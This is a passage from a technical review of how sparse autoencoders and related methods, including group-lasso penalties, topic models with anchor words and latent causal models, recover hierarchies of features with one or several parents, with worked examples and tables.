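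The ground truth is known only in their simulations, which include 1,024 families of a parent and two children in 512 dimensions, with eight atoms active per input. When k was also eight, 92% to 99% of latents at every width had activation patterns that persisted in all larger dictionaries. The share of atoms that persisted was lower, rising from 61.5% at 128 latents to 91.8% at 2,048. When k was far too small, the activation patterns persisted much less often.

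### When coverage finds the wrong parent

Peng and colleagues also extracted a hierarchy from the 131,072-latent Gemini dictionary without using known categories. They counted a latent as active if its activation exceeded 0.05, and accepted a pair as parent and child under these conditions:

- Parent and child are active together on at least 100 texts, and the parent is active on more texts than the child.
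- The coverage is at least 70%, after a deduction for small samples. For example, 90 out of 100 counts as 82.6%, and 900 out of 1,000 counts as 88.0%.
- The child is active on at most half of the parent's texts.
- The coverage is at least five times the share of all texts on which the parent is active.

This gave 154,316 pairs. Removing links that skipped a level, such as food to cheddar when both food to cheese and cheese to cheddar qualified, left 114,762. One chain runs from food to potatoes to hash browns, and another from music to jazz to John Coltrane. The published examples were selected by hand, and a language model wrote the labels. Some children are not kinds of their parent. One latent in the food hierarchy responds to the standard sentence about "Percent Daily Values" on nutrition labels, which shows that coverage also picks up texts that merely tend to occur together.

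*Tree SAE* documents two failures of plain activation coverage. The first involves latent 3098 of a four-level Tree SAE, which is active on about 20% of tokens. Its atom lies close to the direction in which the activation vectors vary most, and its activity has no recognisable meaning. Yet it has perfect coverage of most of the sparser, interpretable latents, so the coverage criterion makes it their parent. Peng and colleagues' last condition almost excludes such a latent, because even perfect coverage is only five times its base rate of 20%. The same condition would also reject a genuine parent that is active on more than a fifth of the data.

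The second failure can occur without a dense parent. Latent 1343 of a two-level Tree SAE responds to words about time, such as "today", "morning" and the days of the week. Coverage assigns it three children. Two are special cases, including one that responds to "Monday", but the third, latent 15275, responds to "Republican" and "Democrat". The time latent is only weakly active on these political words, but coverage counts any activation above zero.

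### The reconstruction condition

To exclude such pairs, *Tree SAE* adds a condition on directions. Let d* be the true direction of the child's concept, and let d_p and d_c be the atoms of parent and child, all of length 1. The reconstruction score is

S = min(d*·d_c, d*·d_p).

The score is high only if both atoms point partly along the child's concept, so that both help reconstruct it. The concept's true direction is unknown, so a linear probe that separates the child latent's active tokens from all other tokens stands in for it. The political latent scores much lower with the time latent than the two real children do.

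Cosine with the probe would not be enough on its own. For the "Monday" latent, the time latent ranks only third by cosine. A latent for prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" ranks second, but the coverage condition rules it out because it is not active on every input that activates the "Monday" latent.

Suppose the true direction for labradors is (a + b)/√2, the direction of the labrador input. The table gives both criteria for the running example.

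| Shift t | Coverage | d*·d_p | d*·d_c | Score S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 |

The score falls for positive shifts and is constant for negative ones, while coverage excludes only t = −1. So partial absorption at t = −0.5 passes both as easily as the original pair does.

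The probe adds another problem because it has to separate labradors from everything else, including other dogs. With 20% other dogs, 5% labradors and independent noise of variance 0.1 in each direction, the standard linear classifier (linear discriminant analysis) points mostly along b, and its cosine with a is 0.29. The more often the parent occurs without the child, the less the parent's direction helps the probe, so the score can rule out a true parent for being general.

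### Imposed and inferred pairs

The main comparison in *Tree SAE* uses both conditions. For each autoencoder, the paper takes 100 parent latents from the more active half of the dictionary and finds their children by masked cosine similarity. For the Tree SAE model, it also takes an equal number of children assigned by the built-in tree. A parent-child pair passes if both atoms are among the five, out of about 24,500 in the dictionary, that align best with the child's probe.

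Tree SAE had substantially more passing pairs than the top-k, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs, whichever way the children were chosen. Within Tree SAE, choosing children from the built-in tree worked only slightly better than choosing them by masked cosine similarity. Most of the advantage therefore comes from how the gate and the loss at each level shape the latents during training, and one can recover much of the tree afterwards without the assignments. Some of the assigned pairs still failed the test.

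The comparison somewhat favours Tree SAE. Its gate gives every assigned pair perfect coverage, apart from children of the root, and its loss at each level pushes the parent's atom towards the child's concept, which the reconstruction score measures. Top-k SAEs have neither this gate nor this loss, but their pairs with higher coverage also passed the probe test more often at every sparsity level, so the two conditions tend to go together even where training does not enforce them.

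Imposing a tree keeps the parent active on the child's inputs and avoids a search through billions of pairs. It also gives every latent a place in the tree even if the data contain no hierarchy, and it leaves more latents dead. Looking for a hierarchy in a flat dictionary can turn up none, which makes a positive result more informative. But that method misses absorbed parents, depends on several thresholds, and does not distinguish a relation between concepts from a pattern in the training text.

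An experiment could test whether the method discovers a tree or imposes one by removing the hierarchy from the data. It would take a flat dictionary's codes for real inputs, shuffle each latent's activations independently across those inputs, and multiply the shuffled codes by the dictionary. The resulting vectors would contain the same atoms at the same frequencies, but no atom would imply another. A gated autoencoder trained on them would still build a tree with perfect coverage. The share of its pairs that pass the probe test would be the baseline, and only the excess over that baseline on real data would count as evidence of a hierarchy.

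A second check would be to train the gated autoencoder several times on the real data with different random weights and initial trees. If the tree comes from the data, a child that reappears in two runs should have the same parent in both, and a flat dictionary with a large enough k should yield the same pair. Peng and colleagues' control for random seeds suggests how large the dictionaries could be. At 32,768 latents, 54.5% of atoms had a match in the second run, so if parents and children matched independently, both members of a pair would reappear only about 30% of the time. At 4,096 latents, both would reappear about 76% of the time.

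## Features with more than one parent

In a tree, each atom has one parent, but many features belong under several. Paris is both a city and part of France, a whale is both a mammal and a sea animal, and a German comment in a program is both German text and code.

Suppose a network represents cities by the direction c and French things by f, and adds p for Paris, where the three directions are perpendicular and have length 1. Every Paris input is then c + f + p. With two parents, the equivalent dictionaries differ in two numbers instead of one. The Paris atom can be p − sc − tf for any shifts s and t of at least −1, with weights 1 + s on the city atom and 1 + t on the French atom.

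A tree can keep only one of the two links into Paris. If it drops the link from French, and city and French are the roots of separate trees, the prior still allows the correct code with all three atoms on, but it doesn't require the French atom to be on when the Paris atom is. At s = 0 and t = −1, the Paris atom is p + f, so it absorbs the French feature, and the city and Paris atoms reconstruct the input without the French atom.

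The tree can also hold two copies of Paris, one under each parent. Two atoms with the same direction violate the spark condition even for k = 1, since any split of the weight between them gives the same reconstruction. If each copy absorbs the other parent's direction, giving p + f under city and p + c under French, the copies differ, but the input still does not determine which should be active.

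A single tree needs many duplicate atoms when whole classifications cross. Suppose one classification has m classes, another has n, and every combination occurs. Two separate trees need m + n atoms, but a single tree has to repeat one classification under every class of the other, which takes m + mn. For 10 kinds of animal and 6 habitats, that is 70 atoms instead of 16 (or 66 with the habitats on top). For three classifications of 10 classes each, it is 1,110 instead of 30. Autoencoders with many roots, such as Tree SAE, can keep the classifications in separate trees, so only features like Paris, which depend on both, cause difficulty.

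Crossing classifications can help the data determine a dictionary. The supports that contain "mammal" include {mammal, land} and {mammal, sea}, which share only "mammal". When there are as many kinds as habitats, the supports have the pattern that Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem requires, and a hierarchy rules out this pattern. The weights must also vary, because if they are all 1, adding any vector to every kind atom and subtracting it from every habitat atom leaves the sums unchanged.

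### All parents or any parent

A Paris latent should be on only if both of its parents are, while some other features need only one of their parents to be on. Matched brackets, for example, occur in program code and in mathematics, but rarely in a text that is both.

Statisticians face the same choice in regressions that include both individual variables (main effects) and products of variables (interactions). Bien, Taylor and Tibshirani (2012), in *A lasso for hierarchical interactions*, distinguish strong hierarchy, where an interaction may enter the model only if both of its variables' main effects do, from weak hierarchy, where one is enough.

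One argument for the strong rule is that whether a main effect appears can depend on where a variable's zero is set. If an outcome equals X₁X₂ and X₂ is a temperature in Celsius, rewriting the outcome in terms of the kelvin temperature K gives X₁K − 273.15X₁, which includes a main effect of X₁. This argument does not apply to sparse codes, where zero always means that the feature is absent. Another argument is that the strong rule can reduce the number of variables to measure. Ten coefficients can cover four variables and their six interactions, while ten interactions without main effects can involve up to twenty variables.

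Bien and colleagues require the absolute values of each variable's interactions to add up to at most the size of its main effect. This constraint is not convex, so they use a relaxed version, which still satisfies the hierarchy with probability one. Under the strong rule, an interaction must fit within both parents' limits. Under the weak rule, it has a separate coefficient for each parent, and the model uses their average. With main effects of 2 and 0, the strong rule forbids the interaction, while the weak rule allows coefficients of 2 and 0, which average to 1. Bien and colleagues liken this to the duplicated columns of the latent group lasso. Copying Paris under both of its parents in a tree also gives the weak rule, because either copy can be on with its own parent.

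The data can determine a feature's direction if the feature needs only one of its parents to be active, but not if it needs all of them. Every support that contains Paris also contains city and French, so the Paris atom can shift along either parent's direction. But {code, brackets} and {mathematics, brackets} share only brackets. If the brackets atom tilts towards code, reconstructing brackets in mathematics requires a negative weight on code. If it tilts away from code, those inputs need a third active atom. With one atom for each of the three features, the original direction is therefore the only one that fits every input with at most two active atoms. If the dictionary has spare atoms, an L1 penalty can still replace this solution with separate atoms for brackets in code and brackets in mathematics.

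### Group penalties on a graph

A directed acyclic graph allows several parents per node but no cycles. Yan and Bien (2015), in *Hierarchical Sparse Modeling*, compare the plain overlapping penalty and the latent group lasso on such graphs. The plain penalty groups each node with all its descendants. If Paris has the parents city and French, the groups are {city, Paris}, {French, Paris} and {Paris}. The latent group lasso groups each node with all its ancestors, which gives {city}, {French} and {city, French, Paris}. Both enforce the strong rule. *Learning interactions through hierarchical group-lasso regularization* (2013) also enforces it, by grouping interactions with their main effects.

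The latent version can enforce the weak rule too, with the groups {city}, {French}, {city, Paris} and {French, Paris}, because its supports are typically unions of groups. The plain version cannot, because if it allowed {city, Paris} and {French, Paris}, it would also have to allow their intersection, {Paris}.

As on a tree, the plain penalty shrinks atoms with many ancestors the most. In the earlier example with a parent entry of 2, a child entry of 1 and λ = 0.5, the plain penalty gave (1.51, 0.38), while the latent penalty with weights 1 and √2 gives (1.5, 0.5). Yan and Bien prove that on a long chain this extra shrinkage grows at least exponentially with the distance between two nodes, while the latent penalty shrinks nodes at all depths by comparable amounts. In their simulations of covariance estimation, neither penalty was always more accurate.

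In the Paris example, if both links are present and the parent atoms stay at c and f, the plain ℓ∞ penalty with equal weights selects s = t = 0. If the graph lacks the French link, s stays at 0 but t falls to −0.58, the value that the weighted L1 penalty selected for dog and labrador. The values match because only the child's own heavier penalty protects a parent that has no link to it.

### Why one pass is not enough

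The single pass from the leaves to the root is exact on a tree because any two overlapping groups are nested, which Jenatton and colleagues' proof requires. The city and French groups violate this condition because they share Paris but neither contains the other.

Suppose the entries are 1 for city, 1 for French and 1.5 for Paris, and λd_g is 0.5 for every group. With the ℓ∞ norm, the Paris step lowers Paris to 1. The city step then lowers city and Paris to 0.75, and the French step lowers French and Paris to 0.625. The result, (0.75, 0.625, 0.625), is wrong because the problem has a single solution and is symmetric in city and French, so their values must be equal. The exact answer is ⅔ for all three, with an objective of 1.458, compared with 1.484 for the result above. One can repeat the steps, undoing each group's previous subtraction before computing a new one, but this may not reach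 the exact answer in a finite number of rounds.

Mairal, Jenatton and colleagues (2011), in *Convex and Network Flow Optimization for Structured Sparsity*, solve the ℓ∞ case exactly by treating the subtracted amounts as a flow. Each group has a supply of λd_g, which it can send only to its own atoms, and whatever reaches an atom lowers its entry. The best flow leaves the smallest sum of squares. The algorithm works as follows:

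1. Pool the supplies, 1.5 in the example, and find the best way to spend them if any group could serve any atom. Here this lowers all three entries to ⅔, which takes ⅓ from city, ⅓ from French and ⅚ from Paris.
2. Check with a standard maximum-flow algorithm whether the groups can deliver these amounts. They can, if the Paris group sends ½ to Paris and each of the other two sends ⅓ to its parent atom and ⅙ to Paris.
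3. If they cannot, cut the network at its bottleneck and solve the two parts separately in the same way.

For the ℓ2 norm, Mairal and colleagues give each group its own copy of the variables and force the copies to agree, which requires iterative approximation. Yan and Bien solve the latent penalty exactly on a chain, and handle other graphs by cutting them into chains and cycling through these. *Supervised Feature Selection in Graphs with Path Coding Penalties and Network Flows* (2012) uses network flows for a different penalty, which favours sets of selected features that a few paths through the graph can cover. The number of paths grows exponentially with the size of the graph, but the flow computation takes polynomial time.

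### Letting the data choose the form

All these penalties need the graph in advance. Kemp and Tenenbaum (2008), in *The discovery of structural form*, let the data choose among eight kinds of graph, including separate clusters, chains, rings, trees and grids. Simple growth rules generate the graphs of each form by repeatedly splitting nodes. Given a table of objects and their properties, a search looks for the graph S and form F with the highest probability,

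P(S, F | data) ∝ P(data | S) × P(S | F) × P(F).

The first factor is large when neighbours in the graph have similar properties, and the second is larger for smaller graphs. The method selected a tree for animals, a chain for US Supreme Court judges described by their votes, a ring for colours and a cylinder for cities on the globe. With only a few properties per animal, it selected clusters instead of a tree, so the selected form depends partly on the amount of data.

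A single graph has to account for all the properties, which does not suit animals, since they can be sorted by kind or by habitat. *A probabilistic model of cross-categorization* (Shafto, Kemp and colleagues, 2011) divides the properties into groups and classifies the objects separately for each group, inferring the number of groups and classes. For animals, it produced one classification by biological kind and another by ecology. Suppose 50 yes-or-no properties depend on 10 kinds and another 50 depend on 6 habitats. A single classification needs 60 classes, one for each combination of kind and habitat, with 100 probabilities each, or 6,000 in total. Two classifications need 10 × 50 + 6 × 50 = 800.

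Both models use given properties as input. In a dictionary, these would be the latents' activations, which depend on the shift, so the form or classifications that either model finds would also depend on the shift.

### Latents with several parents

Evidence from language models is limited. When Bussmann and colleagues linked latents across Matryoshka levels by the similarity of their activations, the links often formed a directed acyclic graph instead of a tree. To draw it as a tree, they kept only each latent's most similar parent. Some parents in the graph may be spurious, like the very frequent latent from *Tree SAE* in the previous section.

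Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, trained an autoencoder that can give a latent no parent, one parent or several. It repeats four steps until the dictionary and graph are nearly stable:

1. Score whole sets of candidate parents for each latent. All members must be active together on enough of the child's inputs, their summed contribution to the reconstruction must resemble the child's, and the child must still reduce the error when added to them. The set must also beat its subsets and rival sets by a margin.
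2. Continue training with an extra loss that strengthens the chosen relations.
3. Write the child's atom as a non-negative combination of its parents' atoms plus a remainder, and move the parents' share of the child's weight to the parents.
4. Add latents for errors that persist, then choose all parent sets again.

Step 3 applies the identity that defines the shift. For dog and labrador, it moves any negative t to about 0 and leaves a positive t unchanged.

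Step 1 favours the opposite. In the running example, the resemblance score is 1 − (1 + (1 + 2t)²)/(1 + t²), which is 0.2 at t = −0.5 but −1 at t = 0, where the child's atom is perpendicular to its parent's, so any positive threshold would reject the perpendicular pair. The graph may therefore miss cleanly separated pairs and favour children that still carry part of their parents' directions.

The artificial data had 24 features, of which eight had no parent, eight had one and eight had two. The method found every parent set and rejected all 32 decoys, which included grandparents and incomplete parent sets. Tree SAE found two of the eight single-parent sets and none of the two-parent sets, because a tree allows each feature only one parent. A flat SAE recovered all 24 features without any graph.

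On layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, about 65% of the 30,720 latents had neither parents nor children. Of the 7,091 latents with parents, 1,670 (23.6%) had more than one. The share was already 25% in the graph of the starting dictionary, so later training did not create it. Shen and colleagues then tested the relations that involved several parents on new data. They also searched a flat SAE's latents for parent sets and linked Matryoshka latents by the similarity of their activations.

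| Method | Link predicts activity on new data | Child adds information | Judged meaningful | Absorption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-trained SAE | 97.0% | 91.9% | 75.0% | 9.2% |
| Flat SAE, searched afterwards | 32.6% | 65.8% | 58.3% | 51.4% |
| Matryoshka, linked afterwards | 35.4% | 57.0% | 35.0% | 12.7% |

The first two tests resemble the criteria that built the graph, so they favour the method even on new data. The judgments of meaning are more independent, because a language model made them from automatically written labels without knowing which method had produced each relation. Tree SAE had even less absorption, at 5.1%. Shen and colleagues attribute part of this reduction to its lower L0, but in Chanin and colleagues' spelling experiments, sparser autoencoders had more absorption.

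Shen and colleagues also tested step 3 by itself. Applying it once to a trained SAE reduced full absorption from 38.9% to 27.6% and left the explained variance almost unchanged, as expected from the identity.

The main example is a latent for references to appellants in lawsuits, with three parents: appellate expressions, forms of the words "appeal" and "appellant", and terms for the parties to a case. The child was active on 484 tokens, and all three parents were active on 442 of them. The parents were active together on 448 tokens in total, so the child behaves almost exactly like an interaction of its parents. Together the parents could account for 55% of the child's contribution, and the best single parent for 25%, so the child's atom still points largely along theirs.

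Shen and colleagues chose this case because its legal vocabulary is easy to read, but its parents overlap heavily in meaning. Parents that mostly occur apart, such as "city" and "French", would be a clearer example. WordNet contains many such cases to look for, such as "dog", which it lists under both canines and domestic animals.

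## Hierarchical topic models and anchor words

Long before sparse autoencoders, researchers used topic models of text to learn trees and graphs together with a dictionary. As in the test of the tree-structured norm on text, each data item is a document's list of word frequencies and each atom is a topic, a probability distribution over the vocabulary. The code gives each topic's share of the document, and these shares are non-negative and add up to 1. A newspaper article might be half politics, a third sports and a sixth entertainment. If the columns of A are the topics and the columns of W are the documents' shares, the expected word frequencies are the columns of AW. A typical model has 50 to 100 topics and a vocabulary of thousands of words, so there are far fewer atoms than dimensions. The best-known version, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), treats the topics as a flat list.

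### A tree that grows with the documents

*The nested Chinese restaurant process and Bayesian nonparametric inference of topic hierarchies* (Blei, Griffiths and Jordan, 2007) puts the topics in a tree and infers the tree's shape from the documents. Its prior builds on the Chinese restaurant process, in which customers enter one at a time and choose a table. The n-th customer joins a table of n_i people with probability n_i/(γ + n − 1) and starts a new one with probability γ/(γ + n − 1). For example, with γ = 1 and nine customers at tables of 5, 3 and 1, the tenth joins them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 and starts a new table with probability 0.1.

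In the nested Chinese restaurant process, each table has a card that names another restaurant, where its customers go the next evening. The customers are documents, and the restaurants are the nodes of a tree, each with its own topic. Each document follows one path down from the root. The model generates each word by drawing a level on this path and then a word from the topic at that level. Blei and colleagues fit the model by sampling, redrawing one document's path or one word's level at a time.

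As with the tree-structured norm, the root topic collects the words that all documents use, here because every path includes it. Lower topics collect the words that the documents below them share, and their most frequent words differ from those of their children. The prior contributes to this separation. Suppose the dog topic contains only "dog", and labrador texts use "dog" and "labrador" equally often. A labrador topic that contains only "labrador" fits these texts if each topic supplies half of the words (t = 0). A labrador topic that gives "dog" a quarter of its weight fits equally well if it supplies two thirds of the words (t = −1/3). One of the model's settings gives the expected share of words from each level, and another controls how far documents can deviate from it. If they can deviate only slightly, expecting half of the words from the dog topic selects t = 0, and expecting a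 third selects t = −1/3.

The settings also affect the size of the tree. Blei and colleagues fitted the model to abstracts from three journals.

| Journal | Abstracts | Settings | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Journal of the ACM* | 536 | fixed, three levels | 25 |
| *Journal of the ACM* | 536 | inferred, any depth | about 140 |
| *Psychological Review* | 1,272 | fixed, three levels | 52 |
| *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* | 12,913 | fixed, three levels, smaller γ | 56 |

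In the first tree, function words such as "the" and "of" collected at the root. The second level separated databases, algorithms, programming languages and networking, and the third divided networking into verification and queuing. The same abstracts gave more than five times as many topics when the model inferred its settings. The largest collection gave only four more topics than *Psychological Review*, partly because Blei and colleagues lowered γ to keep the tree a reasonable size.

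The inferred tree still reflects the data as well as the prior. With inferred settings, the hierarchical model predicted held-out abstracts better than LDA did with similar numbers of topics, although Blei and colleagues expect LDA to predict better when it can use many more. They also generated ten small collections from known trees, and the model recovered eight of the trees exactly. Of the other two inferred trees, one had a single misplaced path and the other was more probable than the true tree. The topics in this test had few words and probably little overlap, which makes trees easier to identify.

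### Pachinko allocation

A document that follows a single path can't combine topics from different branches. Li and McCallum's pachinko allocation (2006) allows this by replacing the tree with a directed acyclic graph, in which the leaves are words and the other nodes are topics. Each document draws its own probabilities for moving from each node to its children, and each word takes its own path from the root to a leaf. *Variational Inference In Pachinko Allocation Machines* (2018) describes a version with four levels: the root, super-topics, topics and words. A topic about court cases can then belong to both a "politics" and a "crime" super-topic.

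According to *Nonparametric Bayes Pachinko Allocation* (2012), pachinko allocation can extract many fine-grained topics and describe how they are correlated. The user would otherwise have to choose the number of topics, so the paper proposes a prior that lets the model infer it.

The links in the graph are harder to identify than the topics. Arora, Ge and Moitra (2012), in *Learning Topic Models*, point out that two different sets of pachinko parameters can generate the same distribution over topic mixtures. For example, if two super-topics both lead only to the topic "baseball", the documents depend only on the sum of their parameters at the root, so no amount of text can determine how that sum is divided between them.

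### When word co-occurrence fixes the topics

Even in a flat topic model, more than one set of topics can fit the same documents unless further assumptions are made. Suppose one topic contains only "ball" and another only "vote", and each topic's share of every document is between 30% and 70%. The documents can be reproduced equally well by two mixed topics, one with 70% "ball" and 30% "vote" and the other with the reverse. An anchor word has positive probability in one topic and zero probability in all others. The separability condition requires every topic to have at least one anchor word, which excludes the mixed pair.

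Arora, Ge and Moitra proved that under this condition an algorithm can recover the topics in polynomial time to any desired accuracy, provided that the topics' shares vary enough across documents. The algorithm needs only how often each pair of words occurs in the same document. Topics may be correlated, as a parent and its child must be. The number of documents required by the theorem grows as 1/p⁶, where p is the smallest probability of an anchor word within its topic, so halving p requires 64 times as many documents. The algorithm recovers the topics but not each document's exact shares, because a short document contains too little information to determine them. *A fast algorithm with minimax optimal guarantees for topic models* (Bing, Bunea and Wegkamp, 2019) also recovers the number of topics from the data, under an additional condition on how similar the topics' shares are across documents.

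*Recent Advances in Text Analysis* (Ke, Ji and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of news articles about three topics, politics, finance and crime, with "Nasdaq" as a likely anchor word for finance and "gunshot" for crime. Suppose two words are drawn at random from one document. Each possible first word has a row, which lists the probabilities of all possible second words given that first word. If "gunshot" is an anchor word, it must have come from the crime topic. A word that isn't an anchor may have come from several topics, and its row is the average of the anchor words' rows, weighted by the probability that the word came from each topic. All the rows therefore lie in a triangle with the anchor words' rows at its corners. The table gives an invented example.

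| First word | Politics | Finance | Crime | Position of its row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| senator | 1 | 0 | 0 | corner |
| Nasdaq | 0 | 1 | 0 | corner |
| gunshot | 0 | 0 | 1 | corner |
| tax | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | side between politics and finance |
| fraud | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | interior |

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2012), in *A Practical Algorithm for Topic Modeling with Provable Guarantees*, find the corners and then the topics as follows:

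1. Estimate every word's row from the co-occurrence counts.
2. Pick the row farthest from the origin. Then repeatedly pick the row farthest from the subspace spanned by the rows already picked, until there is one for each topic. Without noise, the farthest row is always at a corner.
3. Reconsider each pick by replacing it with the row farthest from the span of the others.
4. Write every other word's row as a weighted average of the corner rows. The weights estimate the probability of each topic given the word.
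5. Use Bayes' rule to turn these into the probability of each word given the topic. If "fraud" makes up 0.1% of all words and the crime topic produces 20% of them, the probability of "fraud" within crime is 0.5 × 0.001/0.2 = 0.25%.

On real articles, this approach predicted held-out text almost as well as a standard sampling method and was at least ten times faster. Arora and colleagues also generated artificial documents from topics fitted to real text. Some error remained even with exact co-occurrence probabilities. When they gave every topic an artificial anchor word, the error fell almost to zero, so missing anchor words had caused it.

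In the running example, the anchor-word condition selects t = 0. There the topics are "dog" alone and "labrador" alone, so each has an anchor word. For t below 0, the labrador topic also contains "dog", which leaves the dog topic without an anchor word. For t above 0, the labrador topic would need a negative probability for "dog". Choosing t = 0 is right if labrador texts get the word "dog" from the dog topic, but a labrador topic could just as well include "dog" itself, and then the condition does not hold.

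### Topics without anchor words

*Sparse topic modeling via spectral decomposition and thresholding* (2023) observes that many methods that rely on anchor words have no obvious extension to topics without them. In *Anchor-Free Correlated Topic Modeling*, Huang, Fu and Sidiropoulos (2016) replace separability with a weaker condition called "sufficiently scattered". With three topics, dividing each word's topic probabilities by their sum makes the word a point in a triangle. If every topic has an anchor word, the convex hull of these points is the whole triangle. The weaker condition only requires the hull to contain the triangle's inscribed circle, and the hull's sides may touch the circle only where the triangle's sides do. For example, six words that each split 75 to 25 between two topics, one for each choice of main and secondary topic, satisfy the condition, although none is an anchor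 word.

The method factors the co-occurrence matrix P as CECᵀ, where C holds the topics and E their correlations, and chooses the factorisation that minimises |det E|. Replacing the topics C with mixtures CM divides this determinant by (det M)². If every topic has an anchor word, M must have non-negative entries and columns that add up to 1. The determinant of such a matrix is at most 1 in absolute value, and equals 1 only if M just reorders the topics, so any other M increases |det E|. Huang and colleagues prove that the true topics are also the only optimum under the weaker condition.

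They tested the method on news articles that each belonged to a single category, and grouped the articles by their recovered topics. On the TDT2 collection, the groups matched the true categories for 98% of articles when there were three categories and 74% when there were 25. The best of four anchor-word methods reached 75% and 47%. On the Reuters collection, the advantage was about ten percentage points with either number of categories. The theorem applies to the best factorisation, but the algorithm may not find it because the minimisation is not convex.

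### Pure examples among activation vectors

Activation vectors have no obvious counterpart to anchor words, because their entries can be negative and a feature's direction usually involves many of them. The alternative is to put the condition on the codes by assuming that every feature has a pure example, an input on which it occurs alone. Arora and colleagues note that researchers who separate the materials in hyperspectral images call separability the "pure pixel assumption". None of these works applies it to features that imply one another, so the argument below extends their geometry to that case.

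A child by definition never appears without its parent, so only the parent can have pure examples. In the running example, the non-negative combinations of the inputs a and a + b form a cone with edges along a and a + b. A method that looks for pure examples takes these edges as its atoms and returns the absorbed dictionary, t = −1. The data are consistent with this dictionary, because every input is a pure example of one of its two atoms. At t = 0, in contrast, the labrador atom has no pure example.

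The weaker condition of Huang and colleagues does not help when applied to the codes. With two features, it is the same as requiring pure examples. With more features, it requires that sums of non-negative multiples of the codes fill a round cone, which touches each face of the region of non-negative codes at that face's centre. At the centre of the face where the dog weight is zero, the labrador weight is positive. Adding up codes that obey the hierarchy can never produce such a point, because every code with some labrador weight also has some dog weight.

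When the strengths vary, the far edge of the cone depends on the largest ratio of labrador weight to dog weight across inputs. If that ratio is r, the edge points along a + rb, which is the same direction as b + a/r. The shift is then t = −1/r, the lowest that still allows non-negative weights on every input.

| Largest ratio r of child to parent | Shift t | Angle between the child atom and b |
|---|---|---|
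| 1 | −1 | 45° |
| 2 | −0.5 | 27° |
| 10 | −0.1 | 6° |
| 100 | −0.01 | 0.6° |

If the child is sometimes far stronger than its parent, the method therefore almost recovers the original pair, even when the two directions aren't perpendicular. For the earlier labrador direction c, whose cosine with a is 0.6, the edge approaches c as r grows, while the rules that require a right angle give t = 0.6. But the cone doesn't determine r. An edge close to b could belong to a strong child with direction b, or to a child that is never stronger than its parent and whose direction points partly away from a.

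Siblings that occur together cause a different problem. Suppose some texts mention a labrador, some a poodle and some both, and all the weights are 1. The inputs a, a + b₁, a + b₂ and a + b₁ + b₂ are then four edges of the cone. The method therefore needs four atoms, including one for both breeds together, although the three atoms a, b₁ and b₂ can reconstruct every input.

Noise also matters more for activations than for text. A word's row is an average over all the documents containing it, so more documents make it more accurate. Each activation vector is a single point, and a larger sample also includes more extreme errors. If r is 1 and noise doubles the ratio on a single labrador input, the edge moves from t = −1 to t = −0.5. A large dictionary may also have no edges to find. If 16,384 atoms point in random directions in 768 dimensions, their non-negative combinations almost certainly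 fill the whole space. A search for pure examples would then make sense only within a small family of latents, such as a parent and its children.

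## When a hierarchy of hidden causes can be proved from data

With anchor words, the data determine a flat list of topics but not how the topics are related. Researchers in causal discovery, the field that infers cause and effect from data without experiments, have proved that the data sometimes determine a hierarchy too. A latent hierarchical causal model has measured variables at the bottom and hidden, or latent, variables above them. Each variable is a function of its direct causes and independent noise. These latent variables are unrelated to the latents of an autoencoder. A parent is a direct cause, and a child can be present when its parent is absent.

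### Four measurements with one cause

The oldest test, from the psychologist Charles Spearman in the 1920s, needs only four measurements. Suppose one hidden ability with variance 1 causes four exam scores, with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. A score's loading is how much it rises when the ability rises by one unit. Two scores vary together only because of the ability, so their covariance is the product of their loadings. For example, σ₁₂ = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The scores can be split into two pairs in three ways, and in each case the two covariances multiply to 0.3024, the product of all four loadings.

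Now suppose that one ability causes scores 1 and 2, another causes scores 3 and 4, and the two abilities have a correlation of 0.5. Every covariance between the two groups is then half as large.

| Product | One hidden cause | Two hidden causes |
|---|---|---|
| σ₁₂σ₃₄ | 0.3024 | 0.3024 |
| σ₁₃σ₂₄ | 0.3024 | 0.0756 |
| σ₁₄σ₂₃ | 0.3024 | 0.0756 |

The grouping can be identified from the equality that still holds. The covariances of scores 1 and 2 with scores 3 and 4 form a table with rows (0.315, 0.27) and (0.28, 0.24). The first row is 1.125 times the second, so the table has rank 1. This is because everything that links the two pairs passes through one variable. The table for scores 1 and 3 against scores 2 and 4 has rank 2.

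These equalities, the tetrad constraints, would also hold if score 1 caused the other three, so they do not prove that the common cause is hidden. They can also hold by chance for particular values of the loadings. The theorems below therefore assume that measured variables do not cause other variables, and that no equality is a coincidence (*faithfulness*).

### Linear hierarchies

*Latent Hierarchical Causal Structure Discovery with Rank Constraints* (Huang, Low and colleagues, 2022) extended the test to whole hierarchies in which every effect is linear. By their theorem, the rank of the covariance matrix between two groups of measured variables equals the smallest number of hidden variables that separate the groups. Separation means that once the values of those hidden variables are known, one group carries no further information about the other.

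For example, suppose general ability causes verbal and mathematical ability. Verbal ability causes scores 1 to 3, mathematical ability causes scores 4 to 6, and general ability directly causes scores 7 and 8. The algorithm first compares small groups of scores with all the remaining scores. Scores 1 and 2 give rank 1, because verbal ability separates them from the rest. Scores 1 and 4 give rank 2, because separating them takes both verbal and mathematical ability. Merging the overlapping groups of rank 1 gives {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8}, and the algorithm assigns a hidden parent to each.

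It then repeats the test one level up, using the scores in place of their hidden parents. Testing scores 1, 2, 3 and 7 against scores 4, 5, 6 and 8 gives rank 1, because general ability alone separates the two groups. Verbal ability, mathematical ability and scores 7 and 8 therefore share a parent.

This works only if each hidden variable has enough neighbours, meaning parents or children. A single hidden variable needs two pure children, which have no other parent, and two further neighbours. Verbal ability qualifies because scores 1 and 2 are its pure children, and score 3 and general ability are its further neighbours. If it caused only score 1, that score would look like a noisier direct measurement of general ability, and verbal ability could not be detected. When k hidden variables share their children, the group needs k + 1 pure children and k + 1 further neighbours. Other conditions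 govern how such groups may overlap and how many neighbours are needed to test the links between them.

Some things stay undetermined even then:

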